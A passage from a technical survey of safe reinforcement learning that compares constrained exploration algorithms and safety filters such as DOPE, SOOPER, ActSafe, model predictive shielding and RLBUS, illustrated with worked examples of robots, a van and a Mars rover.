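When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, they found that it ran the known policy for long stretches because its pessimism discouraged exploration. Their algorithm, DOPE, keeps the pessimistic costs and optimistic rewards but is also optimistic about the transition probabilities. It chooses a policy and a plausible set of transition probabilities together to get the best predicted result, rather than evaluating policies under the estimated probabilities.

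This could be dangerous because a policy may be safe under the favourable model but unsafe in reality. DOPE avoids this by making the added cost large enough to cover the difference between the model and reality. The regret bound becomes H³S/(τ − c⁰)·√(AK), which is smaller by a factor of √S, or about 7 for a robot with 50 states, but depends on the margin τ − c⁰ in the same way.

DOPE also replaces the switching test with a fixed schedule. It runs the known policy for the first K₀ episodes, where K₀ is of order S²AH⁴/(τ − c⁰)². Bura and colleagues tested it on small problems. For one with 3 states and 6 steps per episode, this expression is about 4,000. In another, the learner streams media over a fast or a slow connection and may use the fast one in at most 5 of the 10 steps on average. The expression is then about 550,000. For the parcel robot it is about 1.2 trillion, before constants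 and logarithms.

In both experiments, the known policy used a fifth of the budget. In results averaged over 20 runs, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP exceeded the budget, but DOPE's regret levelled off much sooner. Less cautious starting policies led to slightly lower regret, even though their smaller margins make the worst-case bound worse. This is probably because these policies earn more reward during the opening phase, which the bound does not reflect.

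### Switching during the episode

OptPess-LP and DOPE certify a policy before an episode and don't change it during the episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduced SOOPER for continuous states and actions. SOOPER instead monitors the cost during the episode and can return control to the known policy, called the prior policy.

At each step the learner proposes an action and adds up two amounts. One is the cost so far. The other is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy. The learner may act only if

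c(so far) + γᵗ·Q(s, a) < τ,

where γ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. The estimate Q comes from a learned model of the dynamics and includes a penalty at every predicted step in proportion to the model's uncertainty there. If the sum reaches the budget, the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the robot has incurred no cost so far, and ignore the discount. Speeding up here and then crawling has a predicted cost of 0.3, and uncertainty adds 0.4. The total of 0.7 is under the budget of 1, so the robot may speed up. Closer to the ledge, the predicted cost is 0.5 and uncertainty adds 0.6. The total of 1.1 is over the budget, so the robot has to crawl. After more episodes, the uncertainty there may shrink to 0.2, which would lower the total to 0.7 and allow the robot to speed up.

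The robot can therefore enter places where the crawling policy would never go, as long as its expected cost would stay within the budget if it crawled from there. Wendl and colleagues prove by induction over the steps that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode.

The learner plans in its model, where it can try dangerous behaviour without harm. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over, and the learner receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from that point. If crawling from there would deliver two parcels and a safer route would deliver five, the learner earns more by finding the safer route. Because the budget is part of the simulated environment, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the planning problem. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages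 exploration.

The regret bound is of order Γ^(7/2)·√K, where Γ, the maximum information gain, measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics. Average regret vanishes only if Γ grows more slowly than K^(1/7). This holds for the squared-exponential kernel, for which Γ grows like a power of log K, but not for every kernel.

The bound also depends on the safety margin, which appears as the smallest amount of budget left over when the prior policy takes over from the best policy. When this amount is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound. The proof also requires the prior policy to choose its actions with some randomness, so that it occasionally takes the actions the best policy would take. With two action dimensions ranging from −1 to 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this requirement contributes a factor of at least 3 million, which the bound then squares. The theorem therefore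 shows that SOOPER eventually learns, but does not give a useful estimate of how long it takes.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The experimental version of SOOPER replaces the model in the theorem with an ensemble of neural networks and measures uncertainty by their disagreement. Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies under altered physics, then let SOOPER continue learning under the true physics in five simulated tasks. They estimated costs from batches of 128 trajectories and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training in all five tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that met the budget.

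Another test separated the two uses of a prior policy, as a fallback and as a starting point for learning. A simulated robot had to reach a goal with a radius of 0.15, after its prior policy had been trained on a goal with a radius of 0.3. Two learners started from scratch, one with the prior policy as its fallback and the other with a hand-written braking rule, and neither learned the task within 200 episodes. A third learner started from the prior policy and used the braking rule as its fallback. It was safe but improved more slowly than SOOPER. A controller that only stops the robot can keep it safe, but a policy that already does part of the task also helps guide exploration.

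Wendl and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled race car, which makes 60 control decisions per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a policy trained in a physics simulator, SOOPER ended with about twice that policy's reward and met the cost limit throughout, again over five seeds. In a second experiment, the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded transitions, or about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it while staying within the limit.

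The limit applies to the average cost, and the cost of hitting a tyre is the car's kinetic energy, so a run can include a gentle bump and still count as safe.

In simulation, SOOPER also stayed within budget when the noise violated the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise added to the next state, but Wendl and colleagues instead disturbed SOOPER's actions by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. The prior policies had trained without this noise but were cautious enough to absorb it, which is another benefit of a wide margin.

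### Cheap from the dock, expensive elsewhere

SOOPER's safety theorem requires a prior policy that meets the budget from the start of the episode under every model the learner initially considers plausible. The regret theorem also requires, in its fourth assumption, that the prior policy's expected future cost be no higher than the best policy's from every state, including states the prior policy would never visit by itself.

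A policy can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose the crawling policy follows a painted line and has an expected cost of 0.2 from the dock. The fastest safe route leaves the line and passes a spot near the ledge, where its expected remaining cost is 0.5. From that spot, the crawling policy would turn slowly towards the line and incur an expected cost of 1.1. SOOPER would therefore hand control to the crawling policy before the robot reached the spot, however much data it had.

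This reduces reward but not safety, because the switching rule checks the prior policy's cost from the current state. Wendl and colleagues note that SOOPER then converges to the best policy among those that still let the prior policy take over within the budget. The assumption therefore requires the prior policy to be a good backup controller from any state that best policy might reach, and watching it run only from the dock provides no evidence of this.

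The proof also assumes that some budget is left over in every possible history of an episode, not just on average. A fast policy that spends two steps beside the ledge in 40% of episodes and none in the rest has an expected cost of 0.8, which meets the budget of 1. But in the bad episodes, the cost reaches the budget on the first step beside the ledge, and the robot switches to crawling even if its model is perfect. Because SOOPER tracks the actual cost, it enforces a stricter limit than the constrained MDP requires and can lose reward permanently.

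### Policies connected to the start

ActSafe, from As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, applies the idea of SafeOpt to policies. It begins with a set of safe policies and adds a new policy π if some π′ already in the set satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ τ.

Here P(π′) is the highest expected cost of π′ under any plausible model, and D(π, π′) bounds how much the cost can change when the learner replaces π′ with π. ActSafe first spends a fixed number of episodes running whichever safe policy should reveal the most about the dynamics. It then maximises reward within the enlarged set.

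With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode is safe and the final policy is within ε of the best policy reachable in a chosen number of expansions. The required number of exploration episodes grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. Reward during these episodes can be arbitrarily low, whereas SOOPER's regret bound includes the reward lost in every episode.

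The initial policies only have to meet the budget, but one whose cost equals the budget can't be used for expansion because it leaves no room for D. Even a comfortable margin allows only tiny changes to the actions. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the cost is at most 1 per step, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a change in the action moves the next state by at most the same amount. D is then about 100,000 times the change in the action, so with a margin of 0.8, one expansion can change the actions by no more than 8 millionths of a unit.

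ActSafe cannot get past unsafe policies to reach safe ones on the other side, just as SafeOpt cannot cross a gap between safe settings. If π is close enough to a safe policy π′ for ActSafe to add it, then any blend of the two is even closer to π′ and must also be safe. Every policy ActSafe adds is therefore connected to the initial set by a path of safe policies. Suppose the platform has a hole in the middle, and the known policy passes it on the left. ActSafe cannot reach a policy that passes on the right, even if that route is faster and safe, because gradually changing one route into the other produces a policy that drives into the hole.

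As and colleagues say that their theoretical algorithm is hard to implement in continuous spaces. Their practical version accepts any policy whose worst-case cost over the plausible models is within the budget. In two simulated tasks with Gaussian process models, this version incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration, while a variant that ignored model uncertainty did. The tasks with camera images had no safe policy to start from, so the learner began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps (less than 5% of the total data) with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. Afterwards it still violated the constraints, but much less than competing methods did. An engineer who uses this design needs a setting where unsafe behaviour during the warm-up does no harm.

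*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search for the worst plausible model with random sampling. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws M possible models of the dynamics and runs a policy only if its expected cost is below a slightly tightened budget in all of them. If M is large enough, at least one sampled model is probably close to the true dynamics, and the tightening accounts for the remaining difference.

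SBSRL assumes that at least one policy stays below the budget by a margin Δ under every initially plausible model. The learner can then find such a policy by planning, so it doesn't have to be given one, but it does need a good model and a valid bound on the model's error.

The margin now determines how accurate the sampled models must be. With Δ = 0.8, two state variables and the same episode length, cost limit and noise as before, one sample must match the true dynamics everywhere to within about 6 millionths. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables and with the square of the bound B on the model's error. For B = 3 and δ = 0.01, it exceeds 37,000 even before the formula accounts for the required accuracy. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large but report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

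SBSRL also explores differently, maximising reward subject to a minimum amount of expected information and stopping when no safe policy would provide that much. Its final policy is then within ε of the best policy reachable from the initial ones through a continuous path of policies that are all safe with some margin. The guarantee again doesn't cover the faster route past the hole. SBSRL might still find that route, because it tests policies against its models rather than by their distance from known ones, and data from the left side may make the models accurate enough on the right.

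In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and came close to the best reward. A variant that checked only the average model exceeded the budget in both tasks. On a race car like the one in the SOOPER experiments, SBSRL improved on a policy learned from recorded drives and stayed safe over three seeds.

### If the known policy is not safe

The probability δ in these theorems covers failures caused by random variation in the data, but not the chance that the starting policy is unsafe. If there is a 5% chance that the starting policy exceeds the budget and δ is 1%, the total chance of a violation can be as high as 6%. Reducing δ to 0.1% lowers this only to 5.1%.

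The consequences of such a mistake depend on the algorithm. Suppose someone has waxed the platform floor, and crawling now costs 1.3 per episode instead of 0.2. Under OptPess-LP, the pessimistic cost of crawling stays at or above 1.3 with high probability, so it never drops below the threshold of 0.6. The robot crawls forever and exceeds the budget by a total of 300 over 1,000 episodes. If crawling costs 0.8, the robot stays within the budget but still never stops crawling, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Either error would eventually show up in the data, but OptPess-LP never compares the measured cost of π⁰ with c⁰, and has no other policy to use if they differ.

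DOPE stops using the known policy after K₀ episodes in any case. It then accepts only policies whose pessimistic cost is within the budget, and this check does not depend on the known policy being safe. The violations therefore stop if any policy passes the check. If none does, the optimisation problem has no solution, and the algorithm does not specify what to do next.

If SOOPER's prior policy is unsafe, it takes over exactly when the learner is uncertain. In the theoretical version of ActSafe, the safe set only grows, so an unsafe policy in the initial set stays there permanently. The practical version tests every policy against the current models and can reject an unsafe one. SBSRL also tests policies this way, but its starting assumption is that the true dynamics lie within the model's plausible range. If they don't, a policy can pass the test in every sampled model and still exceed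 the budget on the real platform.

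## Backup controllers and the states they can recover

SOOPER hands control to its prior policy when the expected cost gets too close to the budget. Engineers use a similar switch to keep a machine out of bad states altogether. A safety filter checks each action the learner proposes before it reaches the machine, and replaces the action if a backup controller might be unable to rescue the system afterward.

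### One checked switch away from safety

Kim and colleagues describe several such filters in a common notation, which this section simplifies slightly:

- C is the set of states that satisfy the constraint.
- π is the learner's policy and π_b is the backup controller.
- S₀ is an invariant set of π_b that lies inside C.
- T_B is the time that π_b has to reach S₀.

The recoverable set is then

R = {x : starting from x, π_b keeps the system in C for a time T_B and ends in S₀}.

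If T_B = 0, R is just S₀. Allowing more time can only add states, because a system that reaches S₀ early stays there.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced model predictive shielding (MPS), which lets the learner act only if a simulation shows that the next state is recoverable. Otherwise, the backup controller acts for one step, and MPS checks again.

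The system then stays safe forever, by induction:

1. The system starts in R. Bastani assumes that it starts in S₀, which is part of R.
2. Suppose that the current state is in R and the check succeeds. The next state is in R, because this is exactly what the filter checked.
3. Suppose that the current state is in R and the check fails. The backup controller acts, and from a state in R it follows a path that stays in C and leads to S₀. One step later the system is further along this path or already in S₀, so the next state is also in R.
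4. Every state in R satisfies the constraint, so the system never violates it.

The proof assumes that the simulation is exact, that S₀ is invariant and that the system starts in a recoverable state. It assumes nothing about π, which can be a neural network with random weights and can change after every step.

Checking one state at a time takes much less computation than verifying a policy in advance for every state, which can take time exponential in the number of state variables. If a simulation takes too long, the filter can abandon it and use the backup controller, which is still safe.

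Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart-pole, which had to move right without its pole tilting more than 0.15 radians. The backup controller had two parts, a recovery policy trained in simulation to bring the pole upright and a linear controller to keep it there. The learner had trained on runs of 200 steps. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe without the filter, and all were safe with it. When Bastani removed the recovery policy, the cart remained safe but hardly moved, because it could not leave S₀.

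### What a wrong model does to the check

Suppose a van is driving towards a wall at 10 metres per second and its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 10²/(2·5) = 10 metres. The learner proposes holding this speed for one more step of 0.5 seconds, which covers 5 metres. The filter should therefore allow the step only if the wall is at least 15 metres away.

If the road is wet and the true braking rate is 4, stopping takes 12.5 metres and the van needs 17.5 metres in all. The filter approves a step at full speed when the van is 16 metres from the wall. Half a second later the van is 11 metres from the wall, another such step fails the check, and the backup controller brakes as hard as it can. The van hits the wall at about 3.5 metres per second.

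Every check was correct for the model, and the backup controller took over when it was supposed to. A larger safety margin would have prevented the crash, but the filter could not determine how large it needed to be. A filter designed for a braking rate of 4 from the start would have stopped the van in time, but it would also have braked earlier than necessary on dry roads.

### Three ways to use the same backup

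MPS, gatekeeper and backup control barrier functions (Backup CBF) all start from a backup controller π_b. Kim and colleagues compare them using a candidate path that follows π for a time T_S and then π_b for a time T_B. The path is valid if it stays in C throughout and ends in S₀.

| Filter | When the learner's action goes through unchanged | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| MPS | The path is valid for T_S = Δt, one control interval | The backup controller acts |
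| gatekeeper | The path is valid for some T_S between 0 and a limit T_H | The backup controller acts |
| Backup CBF | The action does not use up the safety margin of the backup path too quickly | The filter applies the closest action that meets this condition |

The safety margin in the last row, h(x), is the smallest margin anywhere on the predicted backup path, including the margin by which the path ends inside S₀. It is at least zero exactly when x is recoverable. The filter requires

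dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it must stop shrinking when it reaches zero.

For the van, the margin h is the distance that would remain after braking to a stop. At 16 metres from the wall, h = 6. With α(h) = h, the margin may shrink by at most 6 metres per second. Holding the speed would shrink it by 10 metres per second, while braking at 2 metres per second squared would shrink it by 10·(1 − 2/5) = 6. Backup CBF therefore makes the van brake gently at this point. It begins to intervene at 20 metres, whereas MPS does not intervene until the wall is less than 15 metres away and then brakes fully.

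Kim and colleagues also compare the sets of states in which each filter leaves the learner's action unchanged. If Δt ≤ T_H, gatekeeper accepts every state that MPS accepts, because gatekeeper includes T_S = Δt in its search. MPS is thus a special case of gatekeeper.

The relationship with Backup CBF is weaker. If Backup CBF does not change the learner's action at x or at any nearby recoverable state, the learner can continue for a short time without leaving R. A later switch to the backup is then valid, so gatekeeper also accepts x. This argument does not cover states on the boundary of the region that Backup CBF accepts. It may also require a switching time shorter than Δt, which the implemented version of gatekeeper does not try because it searches only multiples of Δt.

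### Judging the learner by its backup

These filters can reject a safe plan because they test whether the backup manoeuvre would work, rather than whether the learner's own plan would. Kim and colleagues call this "safety evaluation on backup".

Suppose the van is 12 metres from a level crossing that is 6 metres wide, and a train is due in 20 seconds. If the van drives on for half a second and then brakes, it will stop on the rails. MPS therefore brakes now, even though the van could cross long before the train arrives. Gatekeeper also checks what happens if the van drives on for a full second before braking. This would stop the van 2 metres beyond the crossing, so Gatekeeper lets the learner continue.

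Half a second later, the van is no longer in the recoverable set, because braking immediately would leave it on the rails. It is safe only if it carries out the rest of the checked plan. Under gatekeeper, a learner that changes its policy or takes random actions to explore would therefore have to commit to the simulated actions until the van was clear of the rails. Under MPS, it can revise its plan after every step.

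In simulation, Kim and colleagues sent a robot down a hallway with a moving obstacle that was as wide as the hallway and faster than the robot. The backup controller steered the robot into a pocket in the side wall. Under MPS and Backup CBF, the robot retreated whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. Under gatekeeper, it waited in the pocket during the obstacle's first pass and then drove on to the goal. In a second simulation, a car in a clear lane had a backup controller that changed lanes, and MPS and Backup CBF triggered unnecessary lane changes.

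| Filter | Hallway: time under the task controller | Hallway: reached the goal | Highway: time under the task controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| MPS | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

These figures are averages over five trials, and the task controllers were hand-designed rather than learned. Gatekeeper also needed longer predictions of the robot and the obstacle, up to 22 seconds in the hallway, because it searched up to 10 seconds ahead and then simulated 12 seconds of the backup. If the model is poor, intervening less often could cause more accidents. With a short search horizon or a coarse grid of switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost like MPS.

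### Planning a new way out at every step

A fixed backup manoeuvre can fail when another would work. If the van is too close to the wall to stop, it might still be able to swerve. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, therefore use a predictive safety filter, which computes a new escape plan at every step. It chooses a sequence of N actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} to

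minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖,

where u_L is the learner's proposed action. The predicted states and actions must satisfy the constraints, and the last state must lie in a terminal set. If some plan begins with u_L and meets these conditions, the learner's action goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter applies the closest action that does begin such a plan.

The terminal set plays the same role as S₀. From any state in the set, a terminal controller can satisfy the constraints forever, so an N-step plan that ends in the set guarantees safety after the plan ends. The system may later leave the terminal set, as long as the terminal controller keeps it within the constraints.

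Because of this freedom, the filter may find a full plan at one step and none at the next. It then relies on the last full plan it found. Suppose N = 20 and the filter found that plan one step ago. The remaining 19 steps still lead to the terminal set, so the filter searches for a 19-step plan, which must exist if the model is exact. If it again finds no 20-step plan at the following step, it searches for an 18-step plan, and so on. When the steps run out, the terminal controller takes over.

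The weakness is again the assumption of an exact model. Wabersich and Zeilinger first restrict the plan to a region where the model is known to be correct, then relax this restriction for a model with uncertain parameters. The true path then lies inside a tube around the planned path with a chosen probability. The tube widens with each predicted step, so the filter tightens the constraints to keep the whole tube safe. For the van, the filter therefore plans a stop well before the wall.

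Even a small error outside the assumed range can leave the optimisation problem without a solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, added a second problem for this case. It penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution, and it steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. This is useful only if the violation can be undone, as when a room has become slightly too warm, but not when a van has hit a wall.

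### Learning more about the dynamics

A learner can enlarge the recoverable set by making its model more accurate. Suppose the van's initial model guarantees only that it can brake at 2 metres per second squared or more. Stopping from 10 metres per second could then take 25 metres, so the learner needs 30 metres to take its next step. If test stops with plenty of room then establish that the rate is at least 3.8, the required distance falls to about 18 metres.

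*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) presents a method of this kind called SafeMPC. It represents the dynamics as a known model plus an unknown error, which it learns with a Gaussian process. As in SafeOpt, the guarantee requires a bound on the error function's norm. At every step, the learner must have a sequence of actions that returns the system to a safe region with high probability. If it cannot find a new sequence, it can still follow the previous one.

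The learner must be able to predict the whole return path, so errors accumulate. SafeMPC encloses the possible states at each step in an ellipsoid. In one dimension, leaving out a term for curvature, its radius r grows as

r_next = (A + L)·r + βσ,

where A is the slope of the known model, L limits how fast the unknown error can change from one state to another, and βσ is the half-width of the Gaussian process's confidence interval. With A = 1, L = 0.5 and βσ = 0.1, the radius is 0.1 after one step, 1.3 after five and 11 after ten. Halving βσ halves all three. A learner with little data can therefore certify only short trips from the safe region, and it extends them as its data accumulates. Wabersich and Zeilinger criticise bounds of this type because they can become prohibitively large, and avoid them in their own filter.

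SafeMPC assumes a safe region and a controller that keeps the system there despite the model's error. The learner can then collect its first data without leaving the region. Koller and colleagues give the example of a simple controller that keeps a car near the centre of its lane at low speed, but they acknowledge that for general systems, such a region and controller are "difficult to find".

### Recovery with an unknown model

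In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) combine model predictive shielding (MPS) with a learned model of the dynamics. They describe the dynamics as unknown but assume the learner has a linear backup controller and a matching invariant set.

Since the model is uncertain, recoverability is defined probabilistically. A state is ε-recoverable if, when the learner acts for one step and the backup controller acts for the next N steps, the system stays safe and reaches the invariant set with probability at least 1 − ε. The filter lets the learner act only in states that are ε_t-recoverable, where ε_t is the risk allowed at step t.

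Their first theorem adds up these risks using the union bound. If the system starts in the invariant set, it stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − (ε₀ + … + ε_T). With ε_t = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 98% for a run of 200 steps and 90% for one of 1,000.

To check a state, the filter uses the Gaussian process to predict an ellipsoid for each of the next N steps. All the ellipsoids must lie in the safe set, and the last must also lie in the invariant set. This takes one calculation per step. Estimating the same risk by simulating random paths would take about 46,000 paths per check for 99% confidence.

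A second theorem shows that a state passing this check is ε_t-recoverable with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability that the model's error bounds hold. The theorem also assumes that the predicted distributions are close enough to Gaussian for higher-order terms to be negligible.

The proof has a gap, because recoverability requires the whole path to be safe, while each ellipsoid is supposed to contain the state only at its own time, with probability 1 − ε_t. The union bound over N + 1 ellipsoids guarantees only 1 − (N + 1)·ε_t for the whole path. With the default horizon of N = 20, the risk per step could be as high as 0.0021, and the guarantee for 200 steps falls from 98% to 58%. The true probability of staying safe may be much higher, because errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur together, but the proof does not establish this.

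The evidence for the Gaussian assumption is also mixed. Goodall and Belardinelli tested it with 5,000 simulated paths per task. In the first obstacle-avoidance task, the predictions failed a normality test at 13 of 21 time steps. With so many samples, a test can detect departures from normality that are too small to matter. But the filter relies on events with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 5,000 paths contain too few of these events to show whether the approximation is accurate for them.

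#### Results, and where the backup came from

By the end of training, the shielded learner was safe in every evaluation on all ten simulated tasks, over five random seeds. On seven tasks, it matched or exceeded the reward of every other method with a perfect safety record. For example, in a task that required a car to gain speed in a valley without hitting a wall, it scored 91, compared with 85 for the MPS baseline, which used the exact dynamics without noise or disturbances. Two methods for constrained MDPs sometimes earned much more reward but violated the constraint in most tasks.

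However, the learner violated constraints early in training, before its model was accurate. The safety theorem does not cover this phase, because the algorithm starts with random experience and the theorem assumes a well-calibrated model. SafeMPC avoids the problem by keeping the system in its safe region until it has enough data.

The backup controllers also relied on knowledge that the learner was not supposed to have. Goodall and Belardinelli computed them from a linear approximation of each environment's dynamics. For the cart-pole and the car in the valley, they also computed the invariant set for the true system, using the known limits on disturbances and noise. For the simpler navigation tasks, they could see from the equations that the point mass could always slow down. They acknowledge this "privileged access", but it limits what the experiments can show, because someone with the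 exact equations could run MPS without learning a model. The method would be more useful to an engineer who has a good model near one resting position and a poor one elsewhere, but the experiments did not test that case.

The most complex task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. Goodall and Belardinelli again linearised the simulator's dynamics, then tested increasingly large candidate sets, running 256 simulations for each. The largest set that passed was tiny compared with the robot's normal range of movement. The filter therefore overrode the learner at every step, so the robot's perfect safety record and full reward for staying upright reflect only the backup controller.

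### Training a second way out

A small recoverable set can result from a poor backup controller rather than from the system itself. Rabiee and Safari (2025) address this in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* with RLBUS, which trains an additional backup policy while the main learner practises its task. Another approach trains backup policies from recorded data.

RLBUS starts with one or more hand-designed backup controllers, each with its own invariant set. For each controller j, let h_j(x) be the smallest safety margin on its predicted path from x. A state is recoverable if at least one controller can rescue the system, so the combined margin is

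h(x) = max{h₁(x), h₂(x), …}.

The implementation uses a smooth approximation of this maximum and a barrier condition like that of Backup CBF. If the van can brake from some states and swerve from others, its recoverable set includes both groups. Adding a backup policy can enlarge this set but cannot remove states from it.

The new policy is a neural network whose training reward is the safety margin of the path it produces. Near a hand-designed invariant set, RLBUS gradually blends the network's action into the action of the hand-designed controller, which has full control inside the set. Rabiee and Safari prove that the system stays safe even if the network is useless at first. The filter simulates the network's path before relying on it, so a bad network doesn't add any states from which the system can recover.

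RLBUS was tested on a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque. One hand-designed backup controller held the pendulum upright and the other held it at 90 degrees. The main learner's reward was highest at 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees, which was outside both controllers' recoverable sets. With only these two controllers, the learner was safe but could not reach that angle. After 100 episodes of RLBUS, the recoverable set had grown to include it. The learner earned more reward and never violated the constraint during training. The same learning algorithm without a filter violated it repeatedly.

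As in MPS, the filter needs the exact dynamics to simulate each backup path. RLBUS therefore explores to find which policies work, with the pendulum's response to its motor already known.

Training the backup policy creates a risk that a fixed controller does not have, because an update could leave the system in a state from which only the old version could have recovered. RLBUS avoids this by updating the policy only between episodes and requiring each new episode to start in a state from which at least one of the current backup policies can recover.

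## Ergodicity, return and resets

RLBUS requires every episode to start in a state from which a backup policy can recover, so someone or something has to put the pendulum there. Many other results on exploration also depend on a way to return. In some, the environment provides it. In others, the learner has to check before each move that it can return, or a person carries the robot back.

### Why ordinary exploration can afford mistakes

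Standard exploration algorithms make the learner try everything. R-MAX, for example, adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every action the learner does not yet know well, which encourages the learner to try those actions. The efficiency proofs for such algorithms assume that the MDP is ergodic, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other.

Suppose the parcel robot has 50 states and 3 actions, must try every action 20 times in every state, and needs at most 40 steps to travel between any two states. Exploration then takes at most 50·3·20·40 = 120,000 steps. The robot may earn little reward during those steps, but they make up only 1% of a run of 12 million steps.

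This argument fails at the ledge, because a robot on the ground can never get back to the platform. The bonus makes a fall more likely, because it draws the robot towards the one action it has never tried, driving over the edge. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers nevertheless present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption.

Resets also limit the loss from a wrong action. In "Heaven or Hell", a learner that picks its first action at random loses 5,000 units of reward on average over 10,000 steps. If someone returns it to the start every 100 steps, it loses 100 units after a wrong choice and picks the other action in the next episode.

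### Getting home when recalled

Moldovan and Abbeel keep the exploration bonus but restrict the learner to policies that probably leave it a way home. They represent its knowledge as a belief, a probability distribution over possible environments. The learner follows an exploration policy until a random recall time T and then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

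P(the learner gets home after time T) ≥ δ.

This probability covers uncertainty about the environment and randomness in the recall time and both journeys. Here δ is the required chance of success, not the permitted chance of failure as in the earlier sections. The learner is recalled with probability 1 − γ at each step, so with γ = 0.99 it explores for about 100 steps on average. Setting δ = 1 would rule out most physical systems, since a helicopter, for example, always has some tiny chance of meeting an unlucky gust.

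The definition asks for one return policy that works across the whole belief. Suppose the learner considers two worlds equally likely. In both, it can move from its home to a place B. In one world the way back from B leads through a state U, in the other it leads through a state L, and the wrong choice is a dead end. A way home exists in both worlds, so a rule that only asked for its existence would let the learner go to B. But the learner does not know which world it is in. If it chooses U with probability q, its chance of getting home is

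½·q + ½·(1 − q) = ½,

whatever the value of q. A policy that goes to B and waits there for the recall is therefore unsafe at any level above 0.5.

Averaging the possible worlds into one is also a mistake. Suppose the way home leads over a kerb that the robot can either always climb or never climb, with equal probability. In the averaged world, each attempt succeeds with probability ½, so a robot that tries ten times has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of not getting home. In reality, a robot that fails once will fail every time, so its chance of getting home is ½ however often it tries.

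Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning 3SAT problems into MDPs. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses with three terms each, and solving it means setting the variables to true or false so that every clause has at least one true term. In the MDP, the path home has one stage for each clause, with one state for each of the clause's terms, and the learner can move on from a state only if its term is true. The belief gives every assignment of true and false to the variables the same probability. The learner therefore has some chance of getting home exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution, so a fast general test for safety would also quickly determine whether any 3SAT problem can be solved.

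### A bound the learner can compute

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the exact condition with a stricter one. They do plan in the averaged world, but with a penalty wherever the learner is unsure what an action does:

σ(s, a) = Σ_s′ E[min(0, P(s′|s, a) − p(s′|s, a))],

where P is the unknown transition probability and p is its average under the belief. The penalty is zero for a well-known action and negative for any other. Counting a return home as a reward of 1, they prove that the expected total in the averaged world, penalties included, is never higher than the true chance of getting home.

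For a kerb that the robot can climb with probability q, the penalty works out at −2q(1 − q) per attempt. The robot makes 1/q attempts on average in the averaged world, so the bound on its chance of getting home is

1 − 2q(1 − q)/q = 2q − 1.

The bound is 0 when q = 0.5 and 0.6 when q = 0.8, while the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8. The method therefore overestimates the probability of failure by a factor of two. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor in a small grid world where the way back was open with probability 0.8.

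The bound splits the problem into two steps, both of which a linear program can solve:

1. Find the return policy with the highest bound v(s) on the chance of getting home from each state s.
2. Find the exploration policy with the highest total of rewards and bonuses for which the expected sum of γᵗ·[(1 − γ)·v(s_t) + γ·σ(s_t, a_t)] is at least δ.

The factor γᵗ(1 − γ) is the probability that the recall comes at step t. The second penalty accounts for the learner's uncertainty about the way out. After every action, the learner updates its belief and solves both problems again. The solution often chooses at random among several actions, which sometimes made the learner wander, so the algorithm takes the safest of those actions instead.

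A safety level of 0.98 applies to each plan separately, because the algorithm treats the current state as home each time it plans. The chance of getting back at the end of the run can therefore be lower than 98%. If 100 plans each used their full 2% allowance, and the failures were independent, the chance of avoiding them all would be about 13%. Turchetta and colleagues likewise describe the guarantee as safety per iteration rather than over all iterations jointly.

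### Craters on Mars

In the grid-world experiments, every square had a random height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop down a cliff of any height but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of the squares next to it. On grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, the safe explorer uncovered a larger share of the map than R-MAX and another standard method. The standard methods kept dropping into pits, where their exploration ended.

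Moldovan and Abbeel then simulated a rover on a real height map of Mars, covering 2 by 1 kilometres and divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but up slopes of only 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
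|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
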